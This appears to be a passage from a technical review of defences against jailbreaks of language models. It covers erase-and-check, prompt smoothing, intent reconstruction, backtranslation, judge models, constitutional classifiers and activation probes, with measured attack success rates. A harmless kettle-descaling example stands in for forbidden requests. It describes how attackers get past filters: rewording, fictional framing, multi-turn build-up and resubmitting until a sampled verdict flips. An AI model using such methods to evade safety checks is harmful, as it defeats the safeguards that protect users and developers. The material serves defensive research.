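Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, obtained a firmer guarantee with erase-and-check, a method that deletes text systematically. It uses a filter that labels text harmful or safe. The method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then removes one token at a time from the end, up to a limit of d tokens, and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the filter labels any version harmful, the method blocks the prompt.

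Suppose the filter flags "How do I descale a kettle?" and an attacker submits "How do I descale a kettle? ladder blue seven". After three deletions (counting each word as one token), the filter receives the original question and flags it. The same reasoning covers any ending of up to d tokens, whatever attack produced it. The method therefore catches attacked prompts at least as often as the filter catches plain ones. In the original tests, the rate for plain prompts was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the job, though the classifier was tested on only 120 prompts similar to its training data.

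The guarantee covers only up to d tokens of added text. If the attacker rewords the question as "What gets limescale out of a kettle?", no deletion will restore the version that the filter detects. The same is true if the attacker replaces a word, because deleting the replacement doesn't restore the original.

Covering additions elsewhere in the prompt takes many more checks. For a prompt of n tokens, the number of versions to check grows roughly as n × d if the added text is one block at any position, and as n^d if the tokens can be scattered. The small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt to check for six scattered tokens.

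Each extra check could also block a legitimate prompt. If the filter had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging the original prompt and each of its 20 shortened versions, a legitimate prompt would have a 19% chance of being blocked. In practice the versions overlap heavily, so the errors are not independent, and Kumar and colleagues trained the small classifier on shortened safe prompts to reduce them. When erasing endings of up to 20 tokens, the method passed 97% to 98% of safe prompts.

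### Results from 2026

Lin and colleagues retested these defences alongside their own, which damages each copy at random and then has a model rewrite it into normal text before the vote. The newest model they used was Qwen2.5, a small open-weight model from 2024. The table shows the success rates of three automated attacks on Qwen2.5 and its accuracy on a standard test of following instructions. For the last two defences, the table shows the version in which a trained network chooses the rewrites.

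| Defence | Gibberish endings | Fluent prompts by another model | Attack combining several strategies | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 32% | 60% | 62% |
| SmoothLLM | 12% | 24% | 53% | 31% |
| Erase-and-check | 10% | 6% | 34% | 34% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2% | 14% | 46% | 56% |
| Damage, then rewrite | 1% | 10% | 38% | 58% |

The two defences that rewrite the prompt performed best overall, but the strongest attack still succeeded on more than a third of requests against each of them. The attacks in the table were prepared against the undefended model. When the attacker could adapt the fluent prompts to the defence, success rates against the three voting methods rose by a few points.

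Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) got worse results with newer models in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, and tried them on six open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. On average, the prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM, 16.0% with SemanticSmooth and 13.2% with erase-and-check. Four of the models refused every prompt even without a defence, so the defences could lower the success rate only on the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

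On Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the random characters disturbed the wording that the model had learned to refuse, much as retokenisation seems to have done in 2023. The evidence for this is weak, though. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it should never make a model answer one, yet the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with it. Differences of this size may come from randomness in the replies or errors by the judge. The test better supports the claim that these defences did little to stop fluent prompts than the claim that they did harm.

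The pattern of votes supports that reading, since extra copies add almost nothing when nearly all of them get the same verdict. Under erase-and-check, every shortened version of a given prompt received the same verdict, even after the software had deleted half of the text. SemanticSmooth's votes also tended to be nearly unanimous.

The hotel scene shows why. Changing a few letters still leaves a request for a scene about descaling a kettle, and a good paraphrase asks for the same scene in other words. A rewriter that preserves meaning better also preserves the harmful request more reliably. Rewriting helps against fluent attacks mainly when it discards the framing, as a summary sometimes does. Some defences deliberately rewrite the prompt into its underlying request.

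Lin and colleagues did find that SemanticSmooth more than halved the success of one fluent attack. The results may differ because their attack prompts had been tuned by software to a particular model, and such prompts may be easier to break than those people share online. But the two experiments also used different models and judges.

### Damage to legitimate prompts

Many legitimate prompts depend on their exact text. Collapsing whitespace can break a Python program, because Python uses indentation to group lines. Replacing words with synonyms can rename a variable in one place but not another. If a user asks for help finding the mistake in "She don't like tea", spelling and grammar repair removes the mistake before the model sees it. Paraphrasing changes the words of a quotation.

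The experiments contain milder examples. SemanticSmooth's past-tense rewrite turned an instruction to write a film review into "Wrote a detailed review". In tests by Lin and colleagues, a user asked for a letter entirely in lower case, but the model used capitals after random damage to the prompt. Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered the quality of replies by roughly 10% to 15%, partly because ChatGPT sometimes answered the prompt instead of rewriting it. They suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector marks as suspicious.

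Another solution is to use the altered copies only for the vote. In Lin and colleagues' system, the model answers the original prompt if most copies get an answer. Otherwise, the user gets one of the refusals. A programmer whose request passes the vote therefore gets a reply to the code as written, but a jailbreak prompt that passes also reaches the model unaltered.

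## Reconstructing the request behind the wording

Intent reconstruction infers the plain request behind a prompt and judges that request instead of the wording. It discards framing such as the hotel scene, which a good paraphrase would keep. All variants that reduce to "Explain how to descale a kettle" therefore get the same verdict.

Reconstructing the request behind a prompt's wording relies on models refusing plainly worded harmful requests far more reliably than disguised ones. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025), three models complied with none of 100 undisguised harmful requests, but automated attacks succeeded on up to 99 of the same 100. A defence that removed the disguise could therefore use the model itself to judge the request.

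### One request in three wordings

Suppose again that a developer has forbidden help with descaling kettles, and that three prompts arrive:

- "how do i DE-SCALE a kettel??"
- "What gets limescale out of a kettle?"
- "Write a scene in which a hotel manager teaches a new porter to descale a kettle."

The defence in *SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most literal version of this idea, and is built from ordinary calls to the model. In the first call, the model receives an instruction to state the user's goal in one concise sentence, to ignore background stories and formatting tricks, and not to answer the prompt. All three prompts should come out as something like "The user wants to know how to descale a kettle." The instruction does not mention harm, which helps avoid needless refusals of ordinary prompts.

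The software then puts a short fixed opening, such as "Can I", in front of the sentence and sends it to the model as a new prompt. If the reply contains a stock refusal phrase, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the model answers the original prompt, so a user who wanted a harmless scene still gets one. The software splits prompts of more than 500 tokens into segments and condenses each one separately. A single refused sentence blocks the whole prompt, which helps catch a request buried in a long text but also makes a long legitimate prompt more likely to be blocked.

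On Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023, six kinds of attack produced replies with an average harm score of 4.34 on a scale from 1 to 5. SAID reduced the score to 1.05, while paraphrasing reduced it only to 2.73. The quality of replies to ordinary prompts fell slightly, from 3.84 to 3.76 out of 5. But the judging step is also sensitive to wording. Chen and colleagues chose the fixed opening for each model from 50 candidates, and on one model a longer opening, "Could you explain...", stopped far fewer harmful requests than "Can I".

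### Stating the intent before answering

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design that keeps the original prompt in the model's context throughout. In the first stage, the model is given the user's prompt and asked to identify its essential intention, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. Its output begins "The essential intention of the query is". In the second stage, which continues the same conversation, the model is told to answer the original prompt with that intention in mind and to follow safety policy strictly. For the hotel scene, the model would first write that the user wants to learn how to descale a kettle, and then refuse.

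Zhang and colleagues tested this defence on eight models with up to five kinds of attack, some handwritten and some automated. The attacks' average success rate fell from 79% to 3% on Vicuna-7B, from 70% to 8% on MPT-30B, and from 4% to 0.2% on GPT-3.5. For most of the attacks, they counted a reply as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase. The average time per prompt on Vicuna-7B rose from 10 to 17 seconds. In a comparison of general helpfulness, DeepSeek-67B's win rate fell from 86% to 79%, but Vicuna-13B's rose slightly.

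Newer tests have been less favourable. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven attacks on three small open-weight models from 2024. With intention analysis, the attacks still succeeded on average 23% of the time on Llama 3.1, 41% on Qwen2.5 and 49% on Gemma 2. These figures are probably too high, because they count every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that count, 12% of plain harmful requests succeeded on Qwen2.5, although a judging model gave the replies the lowest possible harm score.

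Yeo and colleagues used a judging model throughout and counted only replies with the maximum harm score. They allowed one of their attacks up to 200 search steps per request. The table compares intention analysis with their own method, which trains the model to begin every reply by stating the intent.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Prompted to state the intent | Trained to state the intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
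| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewriting by another model | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200-step search | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Rewriting by another model | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200-step search | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Rewriting by another model | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200-step search | 63% | 48% | 0% |

Prompting Qwen to state the intent behind a request achieved very little. Yeo and colleagues found that the stated intentions often missed the hidden harm. Their training data paired 100 jailbreak prompts with explanations of the underlying requests, written by a larger model that had seen both the disguised and plain versions. They added at least five times as many ordinary prompts, also with stated intentions, so that the trained models would not treat stating an intention as a sign of danger. The trained models did better in every comparison, but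 an attacker with 200 steps could still succeed on about half the requests to Qwen.

### Working back from the reply

An attacker writes the prompt and can try to mislead whatever reads it. The reply is harder to control, because it has to contain the help that the attacker wants. Backtranslation, from Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, therefore reconstructs the request from the model's draft reply:

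1. The main model answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
2. A second model receives only the draft and guesses what the user asked. If several requests would fit, it has to give the most harmful one.
3. The software checks whether the guess fits the draft. It calculates how probable the opening words of the draft would be if the guess had been the prompt. If the fit is poor, it discards the guess and sends the draft to the user.
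4. The main model answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal, and otherwise the user gets the original draft.

In the third step, the software averages the logarithm of each token's probability and discards guesses that score −2 or less. A score of −2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token.

The three kettle prompts would produce a list of steps, a recommendation of citric acid, and a dialogue in which a manager explains both. The second model could guess "How do I descale a kettle?" from any of these responses, and it never receives the odd spelling or the instruction to write a scene.

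Wang and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests on three models of the time, using an automated attack that revises its prompts after each reply. When the attack prepared its prompts against the undefended model, backtranslation protected GPT-3.5 on 88% of requests, Llama 2 on 98% and Vicuna on 94%. When the attack could revise its prompts against the defended system, the figures fell to 76%, 94% and 56%. Paraphrasing protected the models on only 64%, 54% and 4% of requests in that harder test. The scoring was lenient, since a judging model rated each reply from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a failure of the defence.

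Vicuna did worst partly because it had little safety training. Like paraphrasing, recovering the plain request does not help if the model would answer that request anyway.

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SENTINEL, which uses the prompt and the reply together, without asking a model to write out the request. It keeps only the short passages of the prompt that match passages of the reply in meaning, then measures how strongly they activate the model's internal pattern for refusing. It repeats this check while the model is writing, so it can stop a harmful reply early. In the hotel scene, "descale a kettle" would match the manager's advice. The manager and the porter would presumably match too, so some of the framing would survive. To allow for this, SENTINEL makes several extracts, removing a different amount of text for each, and averages their scores.

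With SENTINEL, seven attacks on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had success rates of 0% to 7%. Attackers with full access to one of the models also tried to disrupt the matching, and succeeded at most 7% of the time. Prompts that hid the request from the matching tended to produce off-topic replies or gibberish.

### Requests spread over several turns

A user can also build up a request over several messages. For example, someone might ask what the white crust in a kettle is, then why it forms, and finally "How would the porter get rid of it?" A reader who sees only the last message cannot tell what "it" is.

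Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs' Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, combine a check on the prompt with a check on the reply. The forward step, as they define it, uses a model to infer the intention behind the latest prompt, without seeing earlier messages, and decide whether to refuse. If the prompt passes, the main model replies using the whole conversation so far. The backward step then infers an intention from that reply and makes a second decision on refusal. Earlier messages therefore affect the checks only through the reply, which in the kettle example would mention limescale and vinegar and so reveal the request.

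The tests covered eight single-message attacks and two multi-turn attacks, which spread the request over several messages. Without a defence, the stronger multi-turn attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on 47% of requests in one test set. The best of seven other defences reduced this to 23%, and bidirectional inference reduced it to zero. On a set of 144 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, bidirectional inference reduced the success rate from 58% to 1.4%, while the next best defence reduced it to 14%.

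Tong and colleagues also recorded which step caught each attack. The forward step caught most prompts from the stronger multi-turn attack, so single messages often revealed more than the kettle example would. Prompts that assigned the model a persona mostly passed the forward step, but the backward step caught them. For four other attacks, many prompts passed both steps but produced harmless replies because the disguise had diluted the request. The low success rates therefore don't show that the defence recognised every attempt.

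### Assessing and answering in one pass

The models that Yeo and colleagues trained state the intent and answer in a single reply, but most of the other designs need extra calls to a model. Merging those calls can weaken the defence. Zhang and colleagues compared intention analysis in one pass and in two on one set of jailbreaks. About 1% succeeded against Vicuna-13B either way, but against the weaker ChatGLM-6B, 39% succeeded with one pass and only 6% with two.

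Ding and colleagues' defence, SAGE, merges the steps by design. They had noticed that models often recognise a jailbreak when asked to classify it but comply when asked to answer it. Qwen2.5-7B correctly identified 84% of the prompts from one attack as harmful, yet withstood only 8% of them. The researchers also found that disguising a harmful request moved the models' activations towards those for harmless requests, and that an instruction to judge the request moved them back.

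SAGE puts two sets of instructions before the user's prompt. The first tells the model to check whether the content is harmful, whatever its form, and whether an innocent task contains a harmful one. The second tells it to refuse and give a reason if it finds harm, and otherwise to answer helpfully. For the hotel scene, the model should detect that the creative task contains descaling instructions. SAGE doesn't require the model to write down the plain request or its reasoning, so the user gets a single reply that combines the judgment and the answer.

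Across six models and seven attacks, SAGE stopped 99% of jailbreak prompts on average. Its weakest result was on Gemma 2, where 5% of prompts succeeded overall and 18% succeeded with one attack. Two difficult attacks never succeeded against the full version on Gemma 2, but succeeded 84% of the time without the analysis instructions and 87% without the response instructions. SAGE lowered ratings of ordinary replies by 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 5 on the three open-weight models.

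### When the reconstruction is wrong

Reconstructing a request can make a harmless prompt seem harmful. Yeo and colleagues give the example "How can I smash my exam next week", which some defences treated as a request for help with cheating. Their trained model correctly interpreted it as a question about doing well. Backtranslation can also produce a request that has little to do with the reply, so it checks how well the two fit. The average quality of Vicuna's replies to ordinary prompts fell from 6.8 to 6.3 out of 10 with this check and to 6.1 without it.

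A reconstruction can also miss harm, and for mass variation it matters a great deal whether the mistake occurs in reconstructing the request or in judging it. Suppose the model reconstructs 95% of wordings correctly and always refuses the plain request. If the errors are independent, an attacker who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance that at least one gets through. If instead the reconstruction is always right but the judge wrongly allows 5% of plain requests, the attacker gets answers to that 5% and gains nothing by rewording the rest. Reconstruction therefore defeats mass variation only to the extent that its errors don't depend on the wording.

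None of these experiments measured that dependence directly, and a low attack success rate does not prove that the reconstruction was good. Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated intentions with a blank marker or random words. Even when every intention was wrong, fewer than 10% of one set of handwritten jailbreaks succeeded, far below the rate with no defence. They attribute this to the format of the exchange. The second stage also reminds the model to follow safety policy, which may account for part of the effect.

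Conversely, a model can state the intention correctly and still comply. In the same research, MPT-30B identified nearly every intention, but 19% of its final replies in one test were harmful.

Yeo and colleagues provide the best evidence that the reconstruction itself helps. They gave untrained models the intentions written by their trained models as extra context, testing only jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded. The added intentions stopped nearly all of these prompts on GPT-4.1-mini and many on Llama, but had a limited effect on Qwen, which had weaker safety training.

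### When the intent is ambiguous

A student on a security course and a fraudster can both ask "How do phishing emails fool people?" A perfect reconstruction gives the same sentence for both, because it recovers what the user is asking for and not why. "Intent" can mean either the request or the reason for it, but only the request is reliably present in the text. Even a stated reason may be false, since an attacker can claim to be a student.

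Backtranslation prompts a model for the most harmful request that fits the reply, which will sometimes turn a student's question into a fraudster's. SAID prompts for a neutral summary and leaves the decision to the model's ordinary refusal behaviour. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes an intent analyser that reads the whole conversation and tries to infer whether the user wants help with something malicious, even if the user claims otherwise. It takes several votes, and if neither side leads by at least two, it resubmits the request with the competing arguments. Voting reduces the effect of chance, but it can't supply information about the user that the conversation lacks.

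The defence makes models refuse more harmless requests, mainly those that resemble harmful ones. In tests of SENTINEL, the defended models refused 21% to 34% of harmless questions chosen for this resemblance, compared with 2% to 16% without the defence. They refused only 1.6% to 3.1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

A developer can avoid guessing at motives by deciding which answers are too dangerous to give to anyone. That works for detailed weapons instructions but poorly for phishing, because defenders need to understand the attacks. For such dual-use subjects, the developer needs information from outside the prompt, such as a verified employer or the account's history.

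### When the verdict changes between runs

A model normally picks its words partly at random, so a safety judgment it generates as text can change from run to run. In July 2026, *Depth, Not Breadth* reported that self-assessment is weaker against repeated attempts when the model judges and answers in one sampled generation.

If the verdict on a prompt varies between runs, an attacker can resubmit a blocked prompt unchanged until one run allows it. A fixed verdict forces the attacker to find a new wording, which reconstruction can then reduce to the same plain request.

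A defence should separate judging from answering. One call decides whether to allow the request, always choosing the most probable output so that the same prompt gets the same verdict, and a second call writes the answer. The defence must also reconstruct the request the same way each time, because even a perfectly consistent judge can give different verdicts on different descriptions of the same request. Zhang and colleagues and the SAID researchers ran their models without randomness, so their results don't show how the defences would perform in a product that samples its replies.

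Defences that read the reply can't keep the verdict on a prompt constant in this way, because each run produces a new reply, but they can ensure that the same reply always gets the same verdict. The separate judge could also be a classifier trained for the purpose.

*Depth, Not Breadth* measured only the effect on attacks, not how much a separate verdict adds to delay, computing or refusals of legitimate requests. Backtranslation gives a rough idea of the delay, since it makes two further calls after the draft. It raised the average time for an ordinary prompt on Vicuna from 42 to 87 seconds. When Wang and colleagues stopped the last call after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to detect a refusal, the average fell to 50 seconds. The defence then stopped 96% of one automated attack's prompts instead of 98%.

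## Classifiers that judge meaning rather than wording

A semantic filter is a classifier or judging model that allows or blocks text according to its meaning. Unlike intent reconstruction, it doesn't have to write out the plain request first. It can judge "What gets limescale out of a kettle?" directly, and should reach the same verdict on the hotel scene if it has learned what the forbidden subject is. Some semantic filters are general-purpose models that follow written instructions, while others are trained only for this task.

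### A second model as judge

Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, placed a second model, the judge, in front of the main model. They prompted it to decide whether the user's prompt contains anything that could be dangerous to answer, or that someone could intend as a trick or jailbreak. The judge writes out its reasoning step by step and ends with "yes" or "no". Because it also checks for jailbreaking, garbled spelling that might confuse the main model can count as evidence against the prompt.

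The software collects several ratings of the same prompt, 5 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 25 from the smaller Llama 3 8B, whose verdicts varied more. Each "yes" adds two points, each "no" subtracts one, and a positive total blocks the prompt, so two "yes" ratings out of five are enough. If each of the five ratings of a jailbreak prompt has an independent 70% chance of being "yes", this rule blocks the prompt 97% of the time, while a simple majority would block it 84% of the time. But if each rating of a harmless prompt has a 5% chance of being "yes", the rule wrongly blocks 2.3% of harmless prompts, while a majority would block 0.1%.

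With either model, the judge blocked all 1,045 successful jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues had published from their tests of randomly altered prompts, in which success rose over thousands of attempts. Armstrong and colleagues then generated 795,000 altered prompts of their own, found 26,946 that jailbroke Llama 3 8B, and tested the judge on a random 1,000 of these. It blocked 99.8% with Llama and 99.9% with Claude. The same small model that had answered these prompts thus blocked nearly all of them when used as the judge. Out of 250 ordinary prompts, the judge blocked one with Llama and none with Claude.

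All these jailbreaks had succeeded against a model without the judge, but nobody had selected them for getting past the judge. An attacker facing the whole system would keep searching for a variant that got past both the model and the judge. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that their judge would make this kind of attack about 500 times harder. In their replication, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded without a judge. If 0.2% of those also got past the judge, about one attempt in 15,000 would succeed. However, automated attacks can make thousands of attempts per request.

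The estimate also assumes that the judge's misses were spread evenly, but nearly all the harmful prompts that passed asked for slanted political articles, hateful text or sexual fiction, so some requests were probably much easier to get through than others. Every altered prompt also contained the same kind of random noise, which may itself have looked suspicious, whereas the hotel scene would contain no odd spelling. With Llama, the judge missed 2 of 159 harmful requests in plain wording, a higher rate than for the altered ones.

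### From written rules to training data

A provider can also train a filter on examples. Anthropic's first version, described by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, starts from a "constitution", which lists permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes obtaining and purifying controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and common medicines. The researchers turn these lists into a classifier in five steps:

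1. A model trained to be helpful without refusing writes requests that cover the categories in both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software makes further versions of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or applying known jailbreak techniques, and keeps the original label.
4. A model that has read descriptions of known attacks writes new ones.
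5. The researchers train the classifiers on all of this, together with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

The third step, data augmentation, trains the classifier on many forms of the same request. Suppose the constitution restricts instructions for descaling kettles but permits explanations of hard water. The classifier trains on the kettle question in French, in odd capitals and inside the hotel scene, always with the label "restricted". It also trains on a hotel scene about hard water with the label "permitted". Language, spelling and framing no longer predict the label, so the classifier has to rely on the subject. In the experiments, classifiers trained with more kinds of transformation generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. Larger classifiers and larger training sets also helped.

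Sharma and colleagues tested whether this learning carried over to new forms by assembling 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques and transformations left out of the augmentation. The attempts targeted ten questions related to chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

In a separate test, people could adapt their attacks to an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, knew how the system worked and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten target questions with even half the detail of an undefended model. The best participant matched an undefended model's detail on six questions across all their reports. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest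 question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest.

The researchers counted questions because they expect a novice to need reliable help with many steps of a dangerous process. In their illustrative model, a novice completes a step 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. An attacker who gets full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest averages a 77% chance of success per step. Over 50 independent steps, the attacker's chance of finishing is more than 10,000 times lower than with an undefended model. Real steps are not independent, and a novice can ask follow-up questions to fix mistakes, so the actual reduction could be much smaller.

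### Why checking the reply helps

Anthropic's system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. On a random sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone. The prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the reply classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

However an attacker words the kettle question, useful answers resemble one another, so the output classifier handles much less variety than the input classifier. Sharma and colleagues found evidence of this when their output classifiers did better on attacks built from unfamiliar transformations than on those built from familiar ones. They suggest that the replies were familiar to the output classifier even though the prompts were new to the input classifier. Some of the unfamiliar jailbreaks also seemed to make the model write worse answers, which may have looked more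 suspicious.

An output classifier usually has to score an unfinished reply, because users see the text as the model writes it. Anthropic's classifier estimates after each token whether the full reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the score passes a threshold. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, the classifier stopped the reply only after harmful information had appeared in 1.17% of cases.

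Even a fairly weak check on replies can help if it makes different mistakes from the check on prompts. Armstrong and colleagues also had their Llama judge read the replies to the 1,000 successful jailbreaks. It blocked only 760, though the low figure may partly reflect disagreement over which replies were harmful. But it blocked the replies to all three prompts that one of the prompt judges had missed.

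The model that wrote a reply can also assess it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives Claude a short instruction after each response to assess the safety of the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The assessment comes after the response, so it helps the provider find misuse but can't stop that response from reaching the user.

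### Reading the prompt and reply together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's output classifier could miss coded language, and that its input classifier could miss a request whose parts were scattered through a long text. These disguises also made the model less capable, with one reducing Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and another reducing it to 49%. However, the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that weaken the model less.

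Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first, then the prompt and reply together as the model writes. They later used it in a cascade. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system decides those cases by a weighted average of the two scores, with the probe weighted at 55%.

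Human testers attacked each version. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an undefended model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
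| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The final version has the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but that rate is based on a single discovery. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together provide better evidence of an improvement, with 8 discoveries compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. However, the protected model, the questions and the payments to testers changed between some tests.

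Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. No attack drew answers to all eight target queries that were at least half as detailed as an undefended model's. This is a strong result for a system that refuses very little ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show that universal jailbreaks are absent. If testers found them at a steady average rate of one every 580 hours, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours.

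The earlier systems are another reason for caution. The 2025 prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of testing, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a much less strict version of the same design, testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours each. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

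### Probes and what they miss

A probe costs little to run because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. Training one to monitor a reply as it appears is harder, because each training label covers a whole exchange. Two conversations might both begin with a question about the white crust in a kettle, but only one go on to the forbidden instructions. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the harmless opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at token t by

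w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ), summed over all tokens s

Here z_t is the probe's score at that token, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger a block. A smaller τ concentrates the weight on the highest scores. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty if it gives a high score later. A confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a large weight.

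The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them worked better than using either alone. To evade the combination, a variant has to mislead the separate classifier with its wording and also produce harmless-looking activations in the main model.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's probes for Gemini, which have a narrower purpose. They are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they use only the prompt as input. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on other kinds. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts, because a few harmful tokens barely affected the average. The probe they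 selected instead uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed 3%. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a prompted judge.

| Harmful prompts | Missed by the selected probe | Missed by the prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests built up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
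| Requests altered by known jailbreak techniques | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that another model rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe caught more of the known techniques than the judge but missed twice as many of the stories. A filter can therefore do well on a list of familiar jailbreaks and still fail on something like the hotel scene. A cascade that used the judge only for the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain made fewer errors overall than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

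Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. The miss rates cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's results, which came from human attacks on a system that also read the replies. Cybersecurity is also an especially hard subject to filter, because requests from attackers and defenders look similar. Kramár's team calls training probes on replies an important next step.

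The AI company Reflection AI has built a probe that reads both sides of a conversation and keeps a running summary of it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained the probe on conversations divided into short, individually labelled passages so that it could distinguish a harmful request from a harmless reply. The probe's threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the main test, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose model used as a judge. However, general-purpose models did better than the probe on isolated cybersecurity requests when false positives had to be rare.

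Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Reflection AI's Beam model. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%, about a fifteenth of the original rate. But the number of harmful tasks, out of 88, with at least one unflagged success fell only to about a fifth, from 77 to 16. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so the test does not show what they could achieve by adapting to it.

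### What a certificate covers

A developer can get a statistical guarantee for a prompted judge as well as a test score. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer sets a limit on the share of attacks the judge may miss. Software then searches for instructions that let through as many harmless inputs as possible within that limit. It certifies the instructions only if an upper bound on the miss rate, calculated from attacks not used in the search, is below the limit.

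Suppose a judge catches all 100 attacks in such a test. A judge with a true miss rate of 2.3% would still do so about 10% of the time, so the developer can be 90% confident only that the rate is below 2.3%. If the developer tried 20 sets of instructions for the judge, one of them might do well by luck. Keeping the same confidence for all 20 raises the upper bound on the miss rate to 5.2%.

Jawad and colleagues tested the method mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. They set the limit at 20% and repeated one experiment on 50 random splits of the data. The software found judge instructions it could certify for 49 of them, and all 49 judges stayed within the limit on new attacks.

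The guarantee applies to attacks drawn at random from the same source as the test examples, with one attempt each, so it has the same limitation as ASR@1. One judge might miss every wording of a tenth of the requests, while another misses a tenth of the wordings of every request. Both can receive the same guarantee, but rewording a blocked request helps an attacker only against the second.

The researchers also tried up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. A judge with uncertified instructions, which had missed 37% of attacks in the ordinary test, let through at least one variant of 80% of the 30 attacks within 40 attempts. A judge certified at a 10% limit let through at least one variant of no more than 7% of the attacks, even after 100 attempts. This suggests the certified judge usually gave all variants of an attack the same verdict. But 7% of 30 attacks is only two, and the certified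 judge had blocked 42% of harmless texts in the main test. Jawad and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover repeated attempts or attackers who adapt.

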